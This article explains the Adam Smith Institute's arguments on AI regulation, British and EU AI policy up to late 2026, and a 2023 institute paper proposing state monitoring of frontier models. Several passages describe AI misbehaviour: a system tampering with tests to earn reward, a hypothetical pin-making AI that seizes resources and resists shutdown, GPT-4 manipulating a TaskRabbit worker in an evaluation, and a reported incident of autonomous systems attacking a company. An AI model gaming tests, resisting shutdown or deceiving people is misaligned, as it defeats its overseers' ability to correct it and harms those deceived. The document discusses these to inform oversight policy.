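# The Adam Smith Institute on AI regulation and economic growth

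## The institute, its writers on AI and the British policy they address

The Adam Smith Institute is a free-market think tank in London, named after the Scottish philosopher and economist who wrote *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Madsen Pirie and the brothers Eamonn and Stuart Butler founded it in 1977, having studied together at the University of St Andrews. Its staff and fellows publish policy papers, write a blog, brief journalists and politicians, and speak at schools and universities, mostly in favour of lower taxes, lighter regulation and a smaller state. They have written about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2020. Most of them oppose regulating AI before anyone has shown harm, although a 2023 institute paper recommended state oversight of the most advanced systems.

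### Aims, politics and money

The Adam Smith Institute states on its home page that its mission is to use free markets "to create a richer, freer, better Britain". It groups its aims under abundance, freedom and responsibility. It mentions AI once, under abundance, as an example of an industry that Britain should allow to grow. After addressing housing, energy and transport, it asks for "a business environment that encourages ambition, from Artificial Intelligence to aerospace".

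The institute says more about AI in a longer description of itself in Smart Thinking's *Adam Smith Institute*, an entry on a website that collects the work of British think tanks. One of its three research themes is future technology, which includes AI, quantum computing, nuclear energy and digital assets. The stated goal is a legal environment in which firms can deploy and export such technologies "safely, successfully and rapidly". Under another theme, the institute calls for less red tape and for new rules that suit the industry they govern, so its stated position allows for some regulation.

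The institute made its reputation in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government drew on its ideas for selling state-owned industries. Douglas Mason, who wrote regularly for the institute, proposed replacing local property rates with a flat charge per person, and the government introduced a version of this, the poll tax, in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales in 1990. John Major's government later privatised British Rail along lines the institute had proposed in 1987. Pirie has said that the institute proposes things people consider on the edge of lunacy, which soon afterwards are on the edge of policy. The institute also prides itself on shifting the "Overton window", the range of policies that mainstream opinion will entertain. Its AI papers may therefore include proposals intended to move a debate, which the writers do not expect a minister to adopt as written.

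The institute calls itself independent and non-partisan, but its warmest support today comes from the right. *Pro-growth reforms could add over £400bn to UK GDP*, the Adam Smith Institute's press release for its main growth paper in early 2026, carried endorsements from two Conservative frontbenchers, Mel Stride and Andrew Griffith, and from Richard Tice, deputy leader of Reform UK, but none from the governing Labour Party. The institute has also supported some Labour policies, praising Tony Blair's welfare-to-work programmes and welcoming the decision to make the Bank of England independent. In November 2025 its chairman put his name to *Tax Reforms for Growth*, a policy brief by Summers, Advani and colleagues (2025) whose other authors included staff of the left-leaning Institute for Public Policy Research and New Economics Foundation.

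The institute does not name its donors. Transparify, a group that rates think tanks on financial disclosure, called it "highly opaque" in 2016, and the British campaign Who Funds You? gave it the lowest of five grades. The Guardian reported that tobacco companies supplied 3 per cent of its income in 2011. Without a public donor list, outsiders cannot tell whether technology companies with a stake in AI rules fund the institute. This is a reason to check its arguments carefully, but it is not evidence for or against them.

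### Who writes about AI for the institute

The views on AI that the Adam Smith Institute publishes vary by author. Its policy papers name their writers, who may be employees, fellows or outsiders, and the views in them are primarily the writers' own. Its blog posts are short polemics, often written in reply to that day's news, and they seldom set out evidence at length. Staff also write under their own names for other outlets. The institute keeps a list of these articles, which in the winter of 2025 to 2026 included pieces in the Spectator, the Conservative website CapX and the left-wing site Left Foot Forward.

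James Lawson wrote a report on AI and jobs in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. He wanted the law to permit new uses of AI by default. The Adam Smith Institute announced the report in a press release, *Embrace AI to kickstart 4th industrial revolution*, which ends with a note that Lawson was a fellow and had written "in a personal capacity". That disclaimer is hard to reconcile with the rest of the release, which presents several of his arguments as the institute's own, including his rejection of a tax on robots. Lawson has since become chairman, the post he held when he signed the tax brief of November 2025.

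*Tipping point*, a discussion paper by Connor Axiotes and Eddie Bolland published on 27 September 2023, departs furthest from this line. It urged the government to think ahead about superintelligence and combined support for AI companies with schemes to monitor them (Axiotes and Bolland, 2023). Axiotes had been the institute's communications director. By the time the paper appeared, he was working for Conjecture, a London AI safety research company, which gave him a professional connection to the people most worried about advanced AI.

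Superintelligence means AI that exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A superintelligent system would also outdo the best scientists, programmers, negotiators and strategists at their own work. The institute's usual initials, ASI, are also the common abbreviation for artificial superintelligence, and Axiotes and Bolland use them in that sense. In 2023 mainly researchers and philosophers used the word "superintelligence". By October 2026 a British minister, Narayan (2026), had spoken of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

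Worries about superintelligence are usually about alignment, which is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a system by rewarding some results and not others, but the system can learn to produce the rewarded results in ways nobody wanted. For example, a system rewarded when software passes tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Such a fault is a nuisance in a weak system, but if a system were more capable than the people supervising it, they might be unable to notice or correct the fault.

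Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Data centres need planning permission and a lot of electricity. The institute's writers have complained for years that Britain makes both too hard to get, so their interest in AI overlaps with their older campaigns.

The blog posts on AI covered here are by Tim Worstall, a senior fellow. They are brief and combative, and usually apply an economic principle to a proposal he dislikes. They show how a free-market economist reacts to a policy, but they are weaker evidence of the institute's considered position than its papers are.

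*The Growth Agenda*, the most recent of the main texts, is by two members of the institute's staff. Jasper Ostle is head of research and education. Mitchell Palmer is the institute's economist and maintains its model of the public finances, and he previously advised the deputy prime minister of New Zealand. The paper ranks 14 policy barriers to British growth, and AI regulation is not one of them. Unlike Lawson in 2020, Ostle and Palmer speak for the institute, describing the paper as its "opening bid" for a programme of reform in the 2030s.

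### British AI policy from the 2023 White Paper to December 2026

These writers were addressing a government that had been wary of AI legislation from the start. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces this wariness to the years after 2016. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" and that existing regulation was sufficient. Boris Johnson's government, looking for economic gains from leaving the European Union, began to call its approach "pro-innovation" in 2021. In July 2022 it asked existing regulators to concentrate on high risks rather than hypothetical ones.

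The White Paper of March 2023 developed this into a national framework. The government proposed no new AI regulator and no general AI law. It asked existing regulators, such as those for data protection, finance, competition and medicines, to apply five shared principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. Regulators would deal with AI when somebody used it. A bank that used a model to decide on loans would answer to the financial regulator, while the company that built the model would face no special rules for building it.

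ChatGPT had come out four months earlier, and ministers soon began to doubt that this was enough. During 2023 Rishi Sunak's government recruited technical specialists into a new team that became known as the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier" was the usual word for the most capable models of the day. In November Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. Axiotes and Bolland had published their paper five weeks before the summit, when the government was more open than ever to arguments about extreme risks. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain still held back from regulating the development of frontier models, whereas the European Union chose to regulate it.

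In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a focus on threats such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. It has no connection with the Adam Smith Institute. By Narayan's count, it employs more than a hundred technical experts, who test advanced models for dangerous abilities, research how to make AI safer and advise ministers. It is not a regulator, and the government has treated companies' cooperation with it as voluntary. In November 2026 the prime minister was still asking companies to be open with it and offering them its help in evaluating their models. Its budget is growing, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million.

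Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. A year later, no bill had appeared. The government put more visible effort into growth. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 set out how Britain could build more compute and use AI more widely in business and public services. The plan proposed AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get planning permission and grid connections faster. In November 2025 the government published a paper on how it would deliver the zones. Ministers and the institute want many of the same things on growth, but they differ over how large a part the state should play.

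Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister in the summer of 2026, and pressure for an AI law grew almost at once. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development and operation of superintelligence in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it. According to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. On 14 September Sobel, as chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for broader legislation covering the whole AI supply chain and for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers, in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

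Kanishka Narayan, whom Burnham had brought into the cabinet as AI minister, declined, telling an audience at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the copyright claim to John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who thought it overstated. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil suit from the copyright owners, which is a commercial deterrent but not a ban. Narayan was more open to legislation in his speech of 12 October, in which he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

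Burnham went further on 30 November, in evidence to the committee of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He read out parts of a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. In the transcript published by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister credits Sunak with founding the AI Security Institute. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept. People should be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The technology should serve the public and be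 kept from those who would misuse it. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

None of this is law yet. Burnham hopes that the G20 group of large economies will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he indicated common international principles should come before a domestic AI bill, and that the government has set no timetable for one. The government's reply to the human rights committee on 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators. Businesses that use AI in Britain must still follow data protection, equality and consumer law and the rules of their own sectors, much as they did when the White Paper came out in 2023.

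## The argument against regulating AI before harm is shown

Writers on the institute's blog defend this reliance on older, general laws because, they argue, nobody yet knows enough about AI to write good rules for it. James Lawson's 2020 report made detailed proposals based on a similar view. In 2023, Axiotes and Bolland criticised the European Union's AI Act for going too far.

### The argument from ignorance

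On 21 July 2023 President Biden said that managing the risks of AI would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Adam Smith Institute's *We can't regulate if we don't know* is a short reply to a social media version of that statement. Its argument has five steps:

1. Nobody knows what AI will be useful for, because nobody knows which jobs it will do better than existing methods.
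2. Nobody knows what harm it may do.
3. A government that wants to plan needs some estimate of costs and benefits, so that it can encourage one use and forbid another. It has no such estimate for AI, so it cannot plan.
4. Only experiment can supply the missing knowledge, and markets are how people carry out such experiments.
5. General laws against killing, poisoning, libel and incitement to violence already apply. Governments cannot usefully go beyond them while they remain ignorant.

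The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument in the 1940s. He held that no central planner can collect the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among millions of people. The blogger goes further, because with AI the knowledge may not exist anywhere yet.

The post is unsigned and undated, but Biden's statement shows that it cannot be earlier than late July 2023. Tim Worstall probably wrote it, because the writer of the neighbouring Adam Smith Institute post, *The current value of Afghanistan's lithium reserves is zero*, uses "us" to introduce a quotation from Worstall, and because the reasoning matches a post he signed. That post, *The difference between it'll happen and we must plan it to happen*, rejects the idea of designing a better economy after an AI bubble bursts, and recommends trying everything and doing more of what works.

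An older Adam Smith Institute post, *We do rather love this debate over AI and regulation*, argues from history. It responds to *How technology might get out of control*, an August 2017 column in which the physicist Mark Buchanan wrote that humanity keeps new technologies under control by exploring their possible bad consequences and agreeing on ways to reduce them (Buchanan, 2017). The post therefore dates from August 2017 or later. It is unsigned, and only its style points to Worstall. The blogger replies that people have never worked this way. They adopt a technology, find that they like it, and only then ask whether it has hurt anyone. The main example is the car. Britain did not extend its drink-driving rules from steam engines to cars until 1925, and did not test drivers until 1934.

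Both dates are broadly right. An Act of 1872 had penalised being drunk in charge of carriages, horses, cattle and steam engines, and the Criminal Justice Act 1925 covered any mechanically propelled vehicle. The Road Traffic Act 1934 introduced the driving test, which became compulsory for new drivers in June 1935. But the blogger leaves out earlier laws that contradict the argument. The Locomotive Act 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead of them, about thirty years before petrol cars reached British roads. The Motor Car Act 1903 required drivers to hold a licence and set a speed limit of 20 miles an hour, when cars were still rare. The 1865 Act disproves the claim that nobody ever regulates first, though a free-market historian could fairly call it a warning against early regulation.

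Buchanan was also closer to the blogger's view than the reply suggests. He described the traditional method to question whether it would survive faster technological change. In *What happens when technology gets out of control*, another printing of the column, he concluded that copying the methods used for slower technologies was probably a mistake.

### Lawson's permissionless innovation

In *These are the droids you're looking for*, Lawson (2020) sets out two rules a government might follow when it is unsure about a new technology. Under the precautionary principle, it restricts a technology that might cause serious harm until someone shows it is safe enough. Under permissionless innovation, anyone may try a technology without prior approval, and the government restricts it only once harm is shown. The rules differ in who has to produce the evidence. For a new medical AI system, the company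 would have to prove safety under the first rule, and a regulator would have to prove harm under the second.

Lawson thinks governments choose precaution by default and lose a great deal by it. He argues that a precautionary country is certain to miss the best outcomes, because entrepreneurs will go elsewhere, and may still suffer the worst ones, because other countries will keep developing AI. His main precedent is the internet. In a 1982 handbook, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned users that sending commercial email over ARPAnet, the internet's predecessor, was illegal. In the 1990s the Clinton administration opened the internet to the public and adopted a policy of minimal regulation. A 1996 law protected internet companies from liability for what their users posted, and Lawson doubts that many online firms could have existed without it.

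Lawson wanted Britain to make a similar commitment by passing an "Unleashing Artificial Intelligence Act", which would make permissionless innovation the legal default. A £5 million independent Office for Removing Barriers to Artificial Intelligence would look for existing and proposed rules that impeded AI. He wanted the office set up in law, like the Office for Budget Responsibility, because earlier promises to scrap two regulations for each new one had failed for lack of enforcement.

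Lawson would allow prohibitions, fines and licensing in extreme cases, if a cost-benefit analysis justifies them. He asks readers to imagine driverless cars that are 99 per cent safer than human drivers. Some would still kill people, but a government that banned them after the first death would cause many more deaths. A ban can also drive an activity underground, where it does more damage.

Lawson relies on the courts to deal with harm after it happens, through contract law and through tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. But he also wants his new Act to limit liabilities. If the Act made it harder to sue AI companies, it would weaken the main safeguard he offers in place of regulation.

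### Learning from mistakes

The blog's argument from ignorance applies to benefits as well as risks. If nobody can estimate either, nobody can say that leaving AI unregulated will turn out well. The blogger's best answer is the fourth step, which holds that ignorance is a reason to permit experiments because they produce knowledge that a ban would not. That is a real advantage, but its value depends on how much harm a failed experiment does.

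Some regulation also produces knowledge. The blogger treats regulation as a way of directing what people do, which requires a forecast. A duty to report accidents, or to test a model and publish the results, requires much less forecasting and would help answer the questions the blogger says nobody can answer.

Regulators also understand some kinds of AI better than others. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, notes that they can assess the risks of older, single-purpose systems reasonably well, but have more difficulty with models like ChatGPT, which people can adapt to an almost unlimited range of uses. The blogger's argument is therefore weak against rules for a program that sorts job applications, and stronger against rules for general-purpose models. Even there, it weakens as evidence of what the models can do accumulates. In 2023 the blogger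 joked that AI was good for writing C-grade school essays. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie concedes that the case for regulating the most powerful models in 2024 relied heavily on hypothetical abilities, but argues that systems powerful enough to justify regulation have now arrived.

Learning from harm also requires that people survive the harm and can reverse it. After a driverless car crash, investigators can find the cause and engineers can correct it in every other car. An engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a superintelligence would give no such opportunity. Axiotes and Bolland devoted a chapter to such irrecoverable events and worried that governments were making AI policy reactively. Lawson avoided the problem in 2020 by setting aside runaway technological growth, citing "many reasons to believe" that it would not come in our lifetimes. That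 is a forecast about AI, and according to the blog, nobody is in a position to make one.

British law already requires advance approval for some technologies. A company cannot ordinarily sell a new medicine, or an airline carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, until a regulator has approved it. The history of medicines partly supports the blogger, because Parliament passed the Medicines Act 1968 only after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. But the Act also required approval for later drugs, including ones not yet invented. Parliament knew what sort of harm an untested drug could do, and did not need to know the effects of each future one. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a drug trial tests a stated treatment for a stated illness, while a general-purpose model has no single use to test.

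### Why early rules may still be bad ones

Lawson argues that policymakers understand new technologies poorly and tend to notice the damage an innovation does while missing its benefits. Their incentives make this worse, because the public can see the victims of a product that a regulator approved, but nobody can identify the people a rejected product would have helped. Mark Littlewood, then director general of the Institute of Economic Affairs, another free-market think tank, predicted a "ratchet effect" in the institute's *The UK risks leading the world in overregulating tech*. He expected Britain to start with balanced AI rules and then make them steadily more cautious, perhaps with no gain in safety.

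Regulation can also protect established companies from competition, because a large developer can hire a compliance department while a start-up may have to give up. Lawson warns that small, concentrated interest groups have more influence on policy than the public, whose interests are spread thinly. This is a good reason to check who gains from a proposed rule, but it does not show that every rule serves incumbents. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* observed in 2023 that challengers to the biggest AI companies were asking for government intervention too.

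Some free-market writers have adjusted the argument to allow for catastrophe. *Europe Blunders on AI*, in the Manhattan Institute's magazine City Journal, recommends narrow rules for catastrophic risks and oversight of the laboratories building the most general systems, with broader regulation delayed until people understand AI better. This keeps most of what the blogger wants and answers the objection about irreversible harm. Matthew Lesh, who was the Adam Smith Institute's head of research when Lawson wrote his report, stayed closer to the blog's position. In *AI overregulation risks human progress*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, he accepted that safety measures would be necessary but wanted them to tackle specific problems as they arose.

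### The EU AI Act and the €31 billion estimate

The European Union chose to regulate in advance. The European Commission's *AI Act* explains that the law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and "nudification" apps. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. Companies that provide high-risk systems must document them, assess them before sale, arrange human oversight and monitor them after sale. A third group must meet transparency rules, and the Act sets no rules for the rest. Separate rules cover general-purpose models.

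The Commission's reason for legislating answers the blogger's fifth step. The Commission says existing laws give some protection but not enough, because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. For example, a rejected job applicant may have a legal right to fair treatment but no way to show that an employer's software was unfair.

Axiotes and Bolland accepted that AI needed regulation, and their paper called for compulsory audits of the riskiest models. But they feared that the EU had gone too far and would stifle innovation. They wrote that the Act would "supposedly" cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. A small or medium-sized firm deploying a high-risk system could face compliance costs of up to €400,000.

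All three figures come from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington. Mueller (2021) published the first two in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, and the €400,000 also appears in his press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The figures refer to the Commission's first draft of April 2021. According to ITIF's summary of the study, published under the same title (2021), Mueller's estimate used the Commission's impact assessment and further analysis.

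Much of that material came from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank that had led the cost study the Commission ordered for the draft. CEPS objected within two months. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) reconstructs how Mueller probably reached €31 billion. CEPS had estimated that compliance could add 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system. Mueller seems to have multiplied this by the highest forecast of all European AI investment between 2021 and 2025. That forecast would have to be about €182 billion to give his result.

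CEPS identified two errors in that calculation. The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which its study assumed were 10 per cent of the total and the Commission estimated at 5 to 15 per cent. The 17 per cent figure is also for a company that does not already meet any of the requirements, but most careful developers test their systems for accuracy anyway. Correcting the first error alone reduces €31 billion to about €3 billion, or €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion using the Commission's range. Correcting the second would reduce it further.

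The figure for small firms has a similar history. CEPS had estimated that a company would spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up a quality management system (internal procedures for keeping a product up to standard) and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Adding the maintenance to the higher set-up cost gives €401,400. A firm would pay that much only if it had no such system already. The draft also placed the duty on providers of high-risk systems, whereas Mueller's press release, and then Axiotes and Bolland, placed it on firms that deploy them. A recruitment agency that only bought CV-sorting software would not have had to pay this.

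CEPS does not discuss the fall in investment of almost 20 per cent. That figure is close to the 17 per cent compliance cost, so it may be the same estimate in another form rather than separate evidence.

CEPS was defending its own work, and it admitted that reasonable researchers could dispute its assumptions. The Center for Data Innovation also has its own interests. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) told readers to look up the center's board members, and Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, called the center "a high-profile US lobbyist". Regardless of those links, the calculation is wrong because it applies a cost for high-risk systems to all AI spending. Mueller's total also left out some costs he could not measure, such as entrepreneurs leaving Europe, and counted no benefits, so it does not meet the cost-benefit test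 that Lawson wanted governments to apply.

Axiotes and Bolland repeated the figures two years after CEPS had responded to them. Their use of "supposedly" suggests they had doubts, but they did not mention the response.

### What the Act requires after the 2026 amendment

The final Act appeared in July 2024. On 29 May 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the most expensive duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

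| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most remaining rules, with enforcement |
| December 2026 | The ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and exams |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

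Most of the costs Mueller estimated for 2021 to 2025 come from high-risk duties that companies still do not have to meet. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public policy professor Philip Haynes, adds that the amendment simplifies some obligations for smaller organisations.

The delay gives the blogger some support. The Act relies on technical standards that tell companies how to comply, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. EU lawmakers had imposed duties before anyone had worked out in detail how to fulfil them. Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein similarly conclude that trying to anticipate risks in comprehensive rules made the rules hard to adapt later, according to the University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology,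 study warns*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, considers the changes largely cosmetic and says that Brussels has only given itself more time.

The institute does not appear to have published a detailed assessment of the Act since 2023. It could now make a better argument than the €31 billion figure. In *Let Europeans use AI*, Grimm imagines a maths teacher in 2028 who builds a weekly quiz that sets each pupil homework at the right level. Grimm made a version in 20 minutes. Because the tool evaluates pupils and steers their learning, it would count as high-risk, and the teacher would probably be its provider. In 2021, CEPS could assume that companies would build such systems and spread the compliance costs over many customers, but a teacher who builds one for a single class cannot spread them.

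## The 2023 superintelligence paper and its case for state oversight

Although Axiotes and Bolland thought the EU had gone too far, they wanted the British government to supervise the most powerful AI systems before anyone had shown that these systems caused harm. They asked it to monitor the largest models while companies were still training them, and to make independent audits compulsory for the riskiest. They also proposed measures on compute, tax, planning and visas to help AI companies grow.

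### Why the authors made an exception for superintelligence

Axiotes and Bolland start from the institute's usual view that new technologies make people richer and freer. They say, without giving a source, that nearly 99 per cent of AI models do no harm, but they worry about a few uses of future systems. A superintelligence could be "agentic", meaning it would have goals and act on them without instructions. Engineers also poorly understand the inner workings of the large language models they build, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. If a company cannot inspect a system's goals, it has no way to confirm before release that they are harmless.

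The paper illustrates the danger with an AI told to make as many pins as possible, which converts everything on Earth into pins and removes the people who get in its way. This adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about paperclips, presumably as a reference to the pin factory at the start of *The Wealth of Nations*. An AI could cause such harm without malice. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system might seek resources and resist shutdown, whatever its developers had asked for. If it could also improve its own code and hardware, it might quickly become too capable for anyone to correct.

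The evidence they give for this is uneven. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century, but that figure is a personal judgement and covers every cause, including pandemics. They also cite a database in which AI incidents and controversies had increased 26-fold since 2012, with a fake video of President Zelensky surrendering as an example. That count rises as more people use AI and more journalists write about it, and a faked video is not evidence that a machine will pursue its own goals. Their figures on research effort are more relevant. They quote an estimate that in 2023 about 300 people worked on alignment and about 100,000 on making AI more capable.

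### Safety as a public good

The economic argument takes up one paragraph, which the authors credit to a chapter by Nick Beckstead and Ord in the government chief scientific adviser's annual report for 2014. A public good benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so everyone would rather somebody else paid, and markets supply too little of it. The authors give street lamps as a local example. Preventing a catastrophe that would reach every country is a public good for the whole world.

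To use invented figures, suppose extra testing would cost a developer £100 million and prevent £10 billion of expected damage worldwide. If the developer's owners would suffer only £10 million of that damage, they lose £90 million by testing, and a rival that skips the tests gets to market first. Customers have little reason to pay more for the safer model, because people who buy the cheaper one enjoy the same protection. A British government that counted only its own citizens would not pay for the tests either. Britain has a little under 1 per cent of the world's population, so if the damage fell evenly, the tests would save British people about £85 million, which is less than the tests cost.

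A free-market economist can accept this argument without believing that officials understand AI better than engineers do. Adam Smith gave the state responsibility for defence and for public works that no individual could profitably maintain. The argument also addresses a weakness in Lawson's reliance on the courts. A company cannot pay more in compensation than it is worth, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to avoid a disaster that would do far more damage than that.

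But the argument does not establish how much safety is missing, or that a government would supply the right amount. Officials have their own incentives, and private supply sometimes does better than theory predicts. In a 1974 study, Ronald Coase found that private owners had built and run many British lighthouses, a textbook public good, and charged ships for the service. The argument also does not justify regulating AI in general. If a company buys a chatbot that gives its customers wrong answers, it loses business and has good reason to change supplier.

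### One training run under the monitoring scheme

The reporting duties in the paper come from a 2023 proposal by Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Before training, the company reports how much compute it expects to use and how well it expects the model to perform on standard tests. It forecasts performance by testing smaller models of the same kind and extending the trend. In this case, it predicts that the new model will be good at writing software but poor at hacking.

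During training, the company must report any substantial change in the planned compute and any highly concerning test result. If the model breaks into a practice network halfway through training, when the company had expected the network to keep it out, the monitors hear of it months before there is a product to sell.

Before release, the company reports the compute it actually used, the compute needed to run the finished model, the results of its capability tests and any plans for further training. After release, it keeps testing and reports any new high-risk abilities, which may appear when users connect the model to other tools, and any substantial changes in the compute needed to run it.

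All this only gives the government information. Axiotes and Bolland go further by quoting Mauricio Baker's study of nuclear arms control, which describes a rule requiring advance approval for training runs with certain high-risk characteristics. Under that rule, the London company might need permission before it started. This would be a licensing system, although their list of recommendations mentions only monitoring and audits. They also want a register of harmful incidents.

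Later events support their decision to start early. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining only the finished model misses serious risks. It cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose in development, long before the usual pre-release tests. Apollo Research also warns that a misaligned model could do damage while its developer is still using it internally. Axiotes and Bolland quote a similar warning from Beth Barnes, a researcher at the testing group ARC Evals, but none of their four stages deals specifically with internal use.

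### Compulsory audits

A company's reports are only as reliable as the company itself, so the paper recommends third-party audits to check them. In these audits, a body independent of the developer would test a model's abilities and risks. Auditors would examine the largest or riskiest models before and after release and publish relevant results, including harms and failures. Companies could also run their own audits, but these would not replace the third-party ones.

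ARC Evals had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with the company's consent. It got the model to manipulate a person into doing a task for it through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring casual help. But ARC Evals tested an older version of the model and lacked some of the data it needed. Axiotes and Bolland concluded that auditors must have "complete and unfettered access" to a model and its training data.

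They cited in support a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, in which 98 per cent of experts agreed that leading laboratories should undergo such audits. The survey had 51 respondents and asked what laboratories should do, not what the law should require.

### Policies held in reserve, and biosecurity

Some of the restrictions in the paper are contingency plans. A table covers seven areas, including healthcare, the media and cyber security, and gives each a "success mode", a "failure mode" and possible responses. If realistic fake video destroyed trust in the news, for instance, the government could force people to disclose their use of AI. According to a note, the responses are for use if the failure occurs, and the paper does not call for introducing all of them immediately. This part of the paper is close to permissionless innovation.

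Waiting makes less sense for the first risk in the table, that somebody uses AI to design a biological weapon. The suggested response is to limit access to verified researchers, but a pandemic might have begun by then. The paper does recommend precautions in a later chapter: licences for research that manipulates high-risk pathogens, regular laboratory inspections, limits on publishing dangerous methods, and a national network to detect unusual pathogens. It also adopts Ord's plan for a government chief risk officer, supported by risk units in departments and an independent institute to audit the work, at an estimated cost of £8.26 million.

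### An international agency and a nuclear statement

British rules would not bind a laboratory in California, and the authors accept that one non-compliant country could endanger the rest. They therefore propose an International Agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would enforce monitoring and audits in member countries, set safety standards, support alignment research and prepare for emergencies. They want Britain to approach rivals as well as allies, because nuclear inspection would have failed without Russia.

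The paper urges haste because, it says, the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1953 and took eight years to pass its first legislation. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, but it was founded in 1957, as the paper states elsewhere, and adopted its first inspection rules in 1961. The lesson about delay still holds. A larger weakness of the nuclear comparison is that uranium is scarce and hard to hide, whereas anyone with a copy of a trained model can duplicate it. Specialised chips are easier to count, and the paper recommends developing ways to verify how companies use the chips without exposing commercial secrets.

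No such agency exists. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes a looser arrangement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members have shared resources and run joint evaluations since 2024. It also records that Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement from the 2025 Paris AI summit. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would revive part of the idea as a set of common principles rather than an inspectorate.

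Axiotes and Bolland also want Britain to seek a joint statement from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, promising to keep AI out of nuclear weapons facilities. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly dismissed the alarm. Axiotes and Bolland fear that AI would make such errors more likely. They urge Britain to follow an American commitment of February 2023 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but Britain had already made that commitment jointly with the United States and France in 2022. Their own proposal is stricter because it would exclude AI from early warning altogether, whereas a promise of human control still allows AI to analyse radar signals for the officer on duty.

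### Regulatory markets and prizes

Two of the proposals use competition to improve safety. In a regulatory market, the government would define what counts as safe, and private regulators would compete to achieve it. The government would accredit the best of them and supervise their work. Axiotes and Bolland take the idea from Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, who published it in 2020. One regulator might rely on automated monitoring and another on resident inspectors, and the government could compare their results. Axiotes and Bolland expect private regulators to adapt faster than a ministry and attract better technical staff.

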